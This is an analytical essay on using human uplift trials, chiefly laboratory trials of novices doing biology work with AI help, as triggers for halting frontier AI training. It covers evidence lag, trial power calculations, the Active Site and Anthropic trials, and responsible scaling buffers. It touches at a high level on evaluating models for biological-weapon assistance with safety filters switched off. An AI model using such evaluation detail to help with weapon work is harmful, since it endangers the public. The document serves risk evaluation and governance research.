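# Can human uplift trials halt AI training in time?

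## Uplift trials, training runs and halt rules

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers give some participants access to the model, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. Many trials concern ordinary work such as programming or legal services. Others concern dangerous work, and the most closely watched of these measure whether a model helps people without scientific training do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon.

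A halt rule stops AI training once a stated condition holds. A developer can adopt one for itself, a state can impose one, or several states can agree on one. The result of an uplift trial seems a natural condition because the trial measures the help that people actually get, while most other tests measure only the model. But a trial needs a model to test, and a laboratory trial takes months, so by the time the result arrives, the developer may have finished training the model that the rule should have prevented.

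### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but is awkward to use. Post-training makes it able to solve tasks and follow instructions. Developers may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and they alternate between such techniques and tests until the model meets their specification. Pretraining and post-training together form one training run, during which the developer saves checkpoints, or copies of the partly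 trained model.

Developers usually give a finished model to their own staff before anyone else, and this internal use can reveal things that earlier tests did not. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI suspended access to a model after limited internal use on long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The last stage is release. The developer may let customers use the model over the internet while keeping its weights (the numbers that make it up) private, or it may publish the weights, after which anyone can copy them and the release can't be undone.

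Developers can run some kind of test at every point along this line, but the kind varies. Before a run starts, they can examine only older or smaller models. During pretraining, they can track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text, and score checkpoints on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Human trials are hard to run at this stage because a base model is a poor laboratory tutor. Researchers would first have to post-train the checkpoint separately, and the main run would move on before the participants finished unless the developer paused it. A checkpoint doesn't resemble the final model closely enough for a trial to be very informative about it until towards the end of post-training, when little training is left to stop.

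### What an uplift trial measures

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 200 people who have never worked in a laboratory and give them a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assign 100 people to a group that may use the internet and 100 to a group that may use the internet and an AI model. Because the assignment is random, any initial differences between the groups, such as in talent or motivation, are due to chance. Five people succeed without the model and fifteen succeed with it, so the uplift is ten percentage points.

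It is also a factor of three, which is how Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, would report it. Their measure is the ratio

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI),

so that U = 1 means no help at all. The ratio makes different tasks comparable, but it conceals the starting point: one success against three gives the same U as five against fifteen. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning of its own kind, because the model has made possible something that these people could not do before. They also recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone, to find out whether the participants contribute anything or merely pass on its output. A halt rule that mentions "uplift" therefore has to specify a difference or a ratio,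 on a named task, for a named sort of person.

Chance also makes the result uncertain. If 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the result is compatible with a true uplift of anywhere from about 2 to about 18 percentage points. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the range is roughly minus 8 to plus 28, so the researchers could not rule out that the model had made people less likely to succeed. Trials this small are common. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, six of them on biology. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. One biology trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Paskov and colleagues also call "uplift"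 something of a misnomer, because some studies find none.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks, which assess a model's outputs against a fixed test set, from trials, which randomly assign people to have AI access or not and measure the effect on them. Benchmarks are much quicker and cheaper, and developers can repeat them on every checkpoint, but a high score is harder to interpret than a low one. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) observed that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous, because a layperson might not know what to ask it or might lack the manual skill to act on a correct answer.

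Righetti proposed working backwards from evidence strong enough to justify very costly measures, such as pausing development. His "gold standard" was a large randomised trial in which non-experts would have perhaps three months to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. He left open what success rate would be alarming, and wondered whether 5% would be enough or whether it would take 50%.

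### What a halt rule stops

A halt rule has to set two numbers, the danger level and the trigger. The danger level is the amount of uplift the rule exists to prevent. The trigger is the measured result that activates the rule. It must be lower than the danger level because models keep improving during the evidence lag, which is the time between choosing which models a trial tests and having a result someone can act on. The gap between the trigger and the danger level is the safety margin, which also has to allow for measurement error.

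Another invented example shows how quickly the margin grows. Suppose the danger level is an uplift of 20 points, new models add one point a month, and the evidence lags by six months. Uplift would then rise by 6 points during the lag. A trial with 100 people in each group can miss the true figure by about 8 points, so the trigger has to be set at 20 − 6 − 8 = 6 points. A trial of that size cannot reliably tell an uplift of 6 points from none, so this cautious rule would sometimes halt training when there was no uplift. Larger trials would reduce the error, but they take longer to recruit for and run, which may lengthen the lag.

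A rule can have any of four targets:

- **A run not yet started.** The developer postpones it, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.
- **A run in progress.** The developer stops and keeps the latest checkpoint, from which it could later resume.
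- **The release of a finished model.** Training is over, and the rule only keeps the model from the public.
- **All further runs.** The rule covers every developer within its reach, at least above some size of model.

Stopping a release is the mildest of these, and the easiest to time a trial for, because the model already exists and can be tested. But it leaves a capable model on the developer's servers. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting frontier development until it can proceed in conditions that are no longer catastrophically dangerous, with inspectors monitoring the medium-sized runs still allowed. Limiting the size of runs does not stop progress by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, models an agreement as a cap on training computation and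 points out that models would keep improving under the cap as data and algorithms got better.

### Why biology, and why several states at once

Proposals for coordinated halts tend to cover many dangers together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit large models at intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from malicious use, loss of control or some other malfunction, the states would have to ensure that development paused. Finke counts engineered pandemics among several risks that signatories might want to reduce. Making biological uplift the condition for a halt would be narrower than either proposal, but the idea has considerable merit.

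Scholefield and colleagues argue for international agreements partly because no jurisdiction can contain the harms of AI. A pandemic is one of the clearest examples, because it spreads across borders. Rival states also already agree on more about biological risk than about other risks. In their *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called biological risk a challenge that no country can manage alone and asked for joint efforts to assess it, including where AI meets the life sciences. The Biological Weapons Convention already binds virtually every nation, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it lacks useful means of enforcement.

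Finke wants the conditions for relaxing an agreement to be both accurate, in the sense of tracking the real risk, and verifiable, but warns that these two aims generally conflict. Conditions for imposing a halt face the same tension. Trial results also have the advantage of being more accurate and verifiable than most other possible conditions, because they concern people and laboratory tasks and come down to a count of who succeeded. Governments that cannot agree on whether AI might one day escape human control could still agree on what such a count means, provided that each trusted whoever ran the trial.

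The argument for acting together is mostly about competition, because a developer or state that halts alone falls behind those that continue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A shared rule is meant to remove that excuse, but it can do so only if the halt is triggered while training is still under way.

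### Where the idea began, and the problem in it

The idea of halting training because of test results goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Their first line of defence was to avoid training dangerous models at all. They proposed that a developer should delay a scheduled training run, or pause one already under way, if the results were worrying enough.

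Shevlane and colleagues proposed that before a frontier run, a developer should examine weaker models, both those from its previous runs and experimental ones built in preparation, and try to forecast what the new run would produce. Once the run began, researchers could repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results were bad, the developer would investigate why the capability had appeared, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model instead. The proposal also advised developers to have other useful work ready for chips left idle by a halt, and not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

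They also saw a weakness in that some capabilities appear only at larger scale, so a small model may give no indication of what a big one will do. People can also take months to discover what an existing model can do. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, performed markedly better once researchers thought of prompting it to reason step by step.

Testing at intervals works well for tests that take hours, but large human studies of harmful uplift can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. Even a trial that took a single afternoon would come too late to prevent the model it tested, because the trial needs that model, or a checkpoint very close to it, and the halt has to come before the model exists. The result can still keep the model from being released, or stop whatever the developer meant to train next. A halt meant to prevent the model itself has to be based on other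 evidence or made without any.

There are three answers to this. First, developers can apply a trial's result to the next training run. This would be a new use for the trials that Righetti proposes holding about twice a year to inform decisions on release and safeguards, in a post giving a personal view on the website of the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Second, developers can forecast uplift before training begins, building on Vaccaro and colleagues' method, which would estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and the results of earlier trials. Third, developers and states can halt training without waiting for trials. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical amount of computation.

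## How long an uplift trial takes and how far models advance meanwhile

All three answers assume that laboratory trials are slow. How slow depends on which stages one counts. Researchers have to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval, recruit participants, run the experiment, analyse the data and publish. The evidence lag starts only when they settle on which models to test. They can do this as late as the day the participants begin, so slow preparation delays a trial without making its result more out of date.

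The best-documented example is the 153-novice trial mentioned above, which the American research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in summer 2025. Enough of its timetable is public to see where most of the time went.

### Preparing and running the Active Site trial

Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote in his post for METR that it took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. They had to invent and pilot the laboratory tasks, get approvals and find participants. The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti put the cost of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, at $2.9 million and that of a benchmark of virology questions at about $0.4 million. He concluded that the main obstacle to running more such trials is a shortage of people who can organise them, and that money matters less.

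Advarra, a company that reviews research on human subjects, approved the protocol and every later amendment. A biosafety committee also gave its approval. The researchers registered their plan before the participants started work, so they could not pick a more striking outcome afterwards. They recruited around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and accepted only people with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Most participants were undergraduates.

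The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' filters, which normally block dangerous biology questions, were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four of its members later admitted to using them occasionally, but excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

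Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and no instructions. They had to work out their own methods and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they could try again as often as they liked. The five tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

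### What the trial found

On the main outcome the AI group did slightly worse. Four of its 77 members succeeded at all three core tasks, against five of the 76 with only the internet. The gap is far too small to mean anything, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The task-by-task rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* are kinder to the models:

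| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core: molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Core: virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Extension: RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant among all 153 participants, although the difference in cell culture comes close. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

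Because so few people finished, the researchers then pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that AI access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from modest harm to a large benefit, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it carries less weight than the main outcome. The interval's upper limit is probably the most useful number, because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's chances at a typical task.

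The trial was too small to say much more. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The constant 8.57 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The planned rates give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the researchers aimed for. But the real success rate without AI was 6.6%. Detecting a doubling of the odds from there, to a success rate of about 12.4%, would take roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part.

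The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A halt rule that treated its result as proof that the models were safe would have been unsafe, because a trial of this size would miss a real doubling nearly two times in three.

### When the result was known

The paper came out on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. The laboratory work took 57 of those days, and the other 180, about three-quarters of the total, came after it ended.

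A developer or government with access to the team could have acted on the result before it was published. The best public evidence of how long before comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025, while the trial was still going on. The institute then asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, to predict the outcome. Three months after that survey, it told them the result and surveyed them again, so they cannot have learned the result before November.

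Active Site must have known the result by then and may have known it well before. It didn't know on the last day of laboratory work, because the researchers adjusted the pass mark for one task after the trial ended and before they learned who had been in which group. But they had already written their analysis code by that point, and the main outcome required only counting nine successes. Active Site's own wait was therefore longer than two months, but could have been much shorter than the public's eight.

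### Models that change during the trial

Active Site gave the AI group access to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so participants had ChatGPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five. Righetti counted four frontier model launches during the trial.

The result therefore describes what novices could do with the changing set of models available in the summer of 2025. It can't be attributed to ChatGPT-5, which participants didn't have while they were learning the basics, or to any one company, since they switched freely between three developers' models. If the AI group had succeeded at an alarming rate, the trial would not have shown whose training to stop, and a halt rule based on it would have had to stop all three developers or none.

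In interviews led from the research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues asked 16 experts about the problems they faced. They sorted these problems into nine kinds and rated how specific each was to language models. Only the possibility that the model changes during the study received the highest rating. Most of the others, such as finding suitable participants, are familiar from medicine and economics.

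Developers do not always announce these changes. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the model had begun to refuse far more requests, although its name had not changed. The team could no longer access the earlier version. The interviewee said that "you're comparing apples and oranges" over a three-month study.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two situations. If only some participants get the new version, the comparison between the groups is in doubt. If everyone in the AI group gets it at once, as in the Active Site trial, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of a system that changed during the trial. The experts proposed that developers guarantee researchers access to fixed versions for the length of a study. The result would then apply to a named model, as a halt rule requires, but it would not cover newer models. A trial that had fixed its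 list of models on 26 June 2025, for example, would have produced no data on ChatGPT-5.

Uplift from a model can also keep rising after a trial ends, even if the developer never changes the model, as users gain practice. One expert expected a complete novice who had never used AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Participants in the Active Site trial showed signs of this inexperience. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they would do after years of getting used to such tools. A trial measures current performance, but a halt rule mainly has to address what users could do after those years.

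Repeating a trial to keep up is expensive because, as one expert pointed out, each new model needs a new group of participants.

### How far models advance in 237 days

No regular series of laboratory trials tracks how fast uplift is growing, so any estimate of how far models advance during a trial has to rely on other measures. Two are widely used. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its maker, the research group Epoch AI, found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. The other measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every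 3.6 months.

For the Active Site trial, the arithmetic is

14 × 237/365 ≈ 9 points on the Epoch index, and

2^(7.8/3.6) ≈ 4.5 times the time horizon,

since 237 days is about 7.8 months. If the best model could finish two-hour tasks half the time when the trial began, the best model when the paper appeared could do the same with nine-hour tasks. The same sums for other starting and finishing points show how much depends on what one counts as the lag:

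| Interval | Days | Epoch index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session to last session | 57 | +2 points | × 1.4 |
| First session to 1 November 2025, the earliest the forecasters could have known | 128 | +5 points | × 2.2 |
| First session to publication | 237 | +9 points | × 4.5 |
| One year, roughly the time needed to set up a new trial | 365 | +14 points | × 10 |

The models to be tested need not be chosen until the end of the period in the last row, so that period isn't an evidence lag. It still matters to anyone who adopts a halt rule before a trial is ready. If states began designing their first laboratory trial only after signing such an agreement, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold before the first participant started.

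The growth rates are uncertain. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models had not changed. With an 89-day doubling time, the time horizon would grow about 6.3-fold between the first session and the paper.

A larger problem is that neither index measures performance in biology, let alone people's ability to do laboratory work. The Epoch index uses tests of models on their own. METR's tasks mostly concern software and can be scored automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do substantially worse under a holistic assessment of their work than under automatic scoring. Laboratory work is even less forgiving, because if a culture dies, the experiment fails even if the plan was sensible.

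Progress in laboratory work may be much slower than these numbers suggest. After learning the result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median prediction for the AI group of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, uplift would rise by only a percentage point or two during an eight-month lag, which is less than the measurement error of any trial yet run. But their median prediction for the AI group in 2025 had been 27%, and the true figure was 5.2%, so they may have overcorrected. The safety margin needed to cover the lag could therefore be very small or very large, depending on how much of the progress seen in software carries over to laboratory work.

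### Shorter trials

One option is to run a shorter trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which the task took about three days. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone was allowed a second attempt.

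On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed it, and chemical tests confirmed the protein in three and two cases, respectively. Each person accounts for 20 percentage points of a group's success rate. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, so both groups' success rates are hard to interpret. They described the results as consistent with uplift but did not claim to have shown it.

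The pilot was quick because its task was fairly easy, but that also limits its value. A beginner could finish the task in three days, and most of the people without AI eventually did, leaving little room for AI to make a difference. Active Site's tasks, by contrast, were so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished. Finding a task of the right difficulty takes a lot of piloting, and Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the investment needed would be immense.

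The short task didn't produce quick evidence either. The paper is dated 15 December 2025, by which time OpenAI had released o3 and ChatGPT-5. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimated that designing such a study, getting it approved, running it and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and concluded that nobody could do this for every new model. They also doubted that small trials should aim for statistical significance, and preferred detailed observation of how people use AI and where they go wrong. Such observation is a reasonable aim for research, but it doesn't produce a number that could trigger a halt in training.

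Developers save more time by skipping laboratory work. In desk-based trials, participants write a plan and experts grade it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) includes an early example. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

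In April 2026, Anthropic described two more trials of this kind in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not made generally available. In one, biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

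Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared to 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet group's. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best plan still had two critical failures. When the model worked alone, its plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists seem to have added little.

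These differences come from small groups tested under slightly different conditions. In an earlier trial, participants had four days with Claude Opus 4.5 and averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than participants using the newer Opus 4.6. The models probably did not get worse between versions, so a difference of one failure may be noise.

In Anthropic's other desk-based trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Outside experts found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to work, and they judged the overall results to be similar to those of earlier models.

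Desk-based trials come much closer than laboratory trials to matching the speed of developers' decisions. Anthropic noted that its risk assessment informs decisions about whether to continue training as well as whether to release. Even so, the company had to run its trials on an earlier checkpoint, because they took longer than automated tests. It then used automated test scores to argue that the checkpoint was about as capable as the final model in the respects that mattered. So even a three-day trial needed a proxy measure to connect it to the model Anthropic was deciding about. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of independent notes on the system card, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026 and the card itself to 7 April. Those six weeks would not have been enough for the laboratory phase of the Active Site trial.

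Desk-based trials are faster than laboratory trials, but they test written protocols rather than laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledged that a perfect written protocol is still a long way from a successful experiment. The participants in its trial were also trained biologists, so their results are weak evidence of what a novice could do. Under a halt rule, a desk-based trial could be used to decide whether a laboratory trial is urgent, but treating the two as interchangeable would be a considerable risk.

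### Which parts of the lag can shrink

Preparation time can shrink the most. Righetti thinks later trials need much less preparation now that one team has learned how to run them, and Active Site intends to repeat its own trial. A permanent team could keep its laboratory, tasks and volunteer pool ready, and could ask the review board to approve a new model as an amendment to an existing protocol. Righetti says adding a model is cheap because most of the cost is fixed. He has also suggested a continuous trial that would take in new participants as new models appear. Reusing a trial's setup works only while the tasks remain relevant, and trials of how much AI helps teams of experts would need new designs.

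Most of the 180 days after the last session could also be cut. Once the scientists have judged the samples, a computer can compare the groups in minutes. Writing a paper and deciding what is safe to publish take far longer, but a developer that has agreed to act on the result does not need to wait for either.

States bound by an agreement face a harder problem, because each needs to be sure that the others haven't tampered with the trial. The Active Site design helps somewhat, because its statistician assigned people to groups using public random numbers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drawn at times registered in advance, so outsiders can check that nobody rigged the assignment. Inspectors from several states could also watch the judging of the samples and learn the result together that day. That would make the lag between states nearly as short as the private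 one, but it would give foreign officials a close view of sensitive research.

The laboratory phase is much harder to shorten, because cells take time to grow and beginners need time to fail and try again. Active Site's researchers suggested that future studies may need to last longer so that more participants have a chance to finish. Someone trying to build a weapon would not have an eight-week deadline, so a shorter trial may underestimate what a patient person could achieve. A trial with 440 people in each group need not last longer than one with 76, since a bigger laboratory can take more people at once, but it would need several times the space and staff.

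If a standing team chose its models on the first day, kept the eight-week laboratory phase and allowed two or three weeks for judging and analysis, the evidence lag would be about 75 days. At the rates above, the best models would gain about 3 points on the Epoch index in that time, and their time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6. With the three-month laboratory phase that Righetti proposed as a gold standard, the lag would be about three and a half months, long enough for the time horizon to roughly double.

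## The case for using trial results to halt the next training run

Even a 75-day trial ends too late to prevent the training of the models it tested, but its results can stop developers from training stronger ones next. If the threshold for halting training is far enough below the danger level, the rule would have allowed the tested models anyway, and the results only have to arrive before a dangerous successor does.

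This approach relies on what people did in a laboratory and needs only one assumption about the future, which is how fast uplift grows. It also suits trials like Active Site's, because if the rule stops every developer's next run, nobody needs to know whose model helped. Existing models stay in service, so developers keep their customers and income during a halt. That should make the rule easier for companies and states to accept.

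### A regular schedule of trials

The rule depends on recent trial results. In his post for METR, Righetti pointed out that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a rigorous trial. He proposed running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, with several models in each. Developers would keep testing every new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, trials could run continuously.

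Righetti meant this schedule for release decisions that developers can reverse, so using it to halt training extends his proposal. The main difference is that a late result does more harm when the aim is to halt training. A developer that learns in March that the model it released in January is riskier than expected can still tighten the model's filters, but it is too late to prevent the model from existing. A halt rule therefore needs a margin that covers everything developers will train before the next decision.

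### How low the trigger has to be

Suppose researchers fix the models for a trial today, and novices using them succeed at a rate of S. The result arrives after the evidence lag, L. If it is below the trigger, the developer starts its next run, which takes R months. By the end of that run, L + R months have passed. If the success rate has been growing by g points a month, novices using the new model will succeed at a rate of about S + g(L + R). The rule works if this is below the danger level, D. The trial may also have measured S too low, which calls for an allowance for error, E. So

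trigger = D − g × (L + R) − E.

As an illustration, let the danger level be 25% success. If 5% of novices succeed with only the internet, which is close to Active Site's 6.6%, that is an uplift of 20 points. Let the success rate grow by one point a month, the evidence lag be eight months and the next run take four. Leaving error aside for the moment,

trigger = 25 − 1 × (8 + 4) = 13%.

The developer would have to stop when 13% of novices succeed, about half the rate that the rule exists to prevent.

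The growth rate is the most doubtful of these numbers. Forecasters predicted that a repeat of the Active Site trial would find 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030, a rise of about one point a year. At that rate, the trigger would be about 24%. At two points a month it would be 1%, which is less than novices achieve without AI, so the rule could not work. With these lags, the rule stops working once growth reaches about 1.7 points a month, because twelve months of such growth would cover the 20 points between 5% and 25%.

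Researchers could measure growth more directly than they do now. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight working hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design compares two generations of models without needing a group that has no AI. It also measures how well people do, which yields more information per person than recording only whether they pass or fail. The 1.8 figure applies only to software research. A biological version would take longer than eight hours, but it could provide the growth rate that the formula needs.

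### What an early warning costs

A lower trigger is harder to distinguish from no uplift. The approximation used above for the size of Active Site's trial also works here, with the constant 7.85 in place of 8.57. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With a 5% success rate in the internet-only group, the numbers needed are

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.20² ≈ 46 people per group to detect 25%, and

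7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1131) / 0.08² ≈ 197 people per group to detect 13%.

The early warning takes 394 people in all, more than two and a half times as many as Active Site recruited. If finding and supervising them lengthens the lag, the trigger falls further and the trial has to grow again. The table shows how quickly this happens when the next run takes four months:

| Growth per month | Evidence lag | Trigger | People per group |
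|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8 months | 23.8% | 51 |
| 1 point | 2.5 months | 18.5% | 85 |
| 1 point | 8 months | 13% | 197 |
| 1 point | 10 months | 11% | 317 |
| 1 point | 12 months | 9% | 635 |
| 1.5 points | 8 months | 7% | 2,210 |

A standing team with a 75-day lag, as in the second row, would need fewer than half as many people in its trial as a team that took eight months. A faster trial can also be smaller here, although there is usually a trade-off between speed and size.

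The allowance for error depends on which result triggers a halt. With 197 people per group, a gap of about 5.7 points is statistically significant, so a rule that halts training on any significant uplift would apply once about 10.7% of the AI group succeeded. This leaves an allowance of 2.3 points below 13%. Even so, if the true rate were 13%, the rule would fail to halt training one time in five. If the rule required a measured rate of 13%, it would fail about half the time, because chance puts a measurement below the true value about as often as above it.

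These conventions come from fields where a false alarm is worse than a miss, but for a halt rule a miss is probably worse. If states accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a true rate of 13%, they would need about 113 people per group. A false alarm would delay training, and researchers could run a larger trial during the delay. They wouldn't have to rush it, because no stronger models would be arriving in the meantime.

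Regular trials could also need fewer participants if they reused earlier internet-only groups. If researchers already knew that exactly 5% of novices succeed without AI, they could detect a rise to 13% with about 79 people, all in the AI group. But that rate may change. Paskov and colleagues report that experts worry because people are growing more familiar with language models and ordinary tools increasingly contain AI. One expert called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline shifts so gradually that a large change in capability goes unnoticed. If AI built into search engines raised the internet-only group's success rate from 5% to 15%, measured uplift would shrink even though the danger had grown.

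A halt rule can avoid this by stating its danger level as a success rate, or by fixing the comparison at a particular date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) fixed the date, comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to a model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Researchers can't easily give participants the internet of 2023, though, and Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

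### Anthropic's testing intervals

At least one developer has built a margin like this into its rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training before a model became too dangerous for the security measures in place. Because serious tests take time, a run could overshoot a threshold before staff finished testing. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to warn early, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" between the warning and the danger. Effective compute measures all progress, including better techniques, by how much computing the old techniques would have needed to achieve it.

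Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in post-training and tools. If a test gave a warning and the security measures weren't ready, the company would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the real threshold, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them.

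A model that narrowly passed one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next, so the sixfold buffer left a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for training that continued while staff ran the test. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about six months, a fourfold increase less than five, and a 1.5-fold increase about six weeks. The buffer therefore suited tests that take weeks. During an eight-month trial, effective compute would grow by a factor of 35^(8/12) ≈ 11. Allowing for fourfold growth between tests as well, the buffer would have to be more than 40-fold.

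Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned experiments comparing people with and without a model, but only as a possible part of testing before deployment. Anthropic did not plan to use human trials to halt the next training run.

Anthropic loosened the scheme in October 2024. It lengthened the three-month interval to six months because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it judged the science of testing too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval, aimed to finish each round of tests within about a month, and made informal forecasts of how much results would improve before the next round. The 2026 version is organised around risk reports and a safety roadmap.

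This history should worry anyone who wants to use the formula. A company with full access to its own models, and with tests far quicker than a laboratory trial, decided after a year that it couldn't reliably quantify its margin. States could assume a high growth rate to be safe, but even 1.5 points a month raises the number of participants needed to more than 4,000.

### Runs that overlap

The formula assumes that the developer waits for a result and then starts a single run. Large developers can have several runs under way at once, and a result that permits one run would normally permit others until the next trial reports. The last of those could start just before the new result arrives. So the interval between trials, T, has to come out of the margin too:

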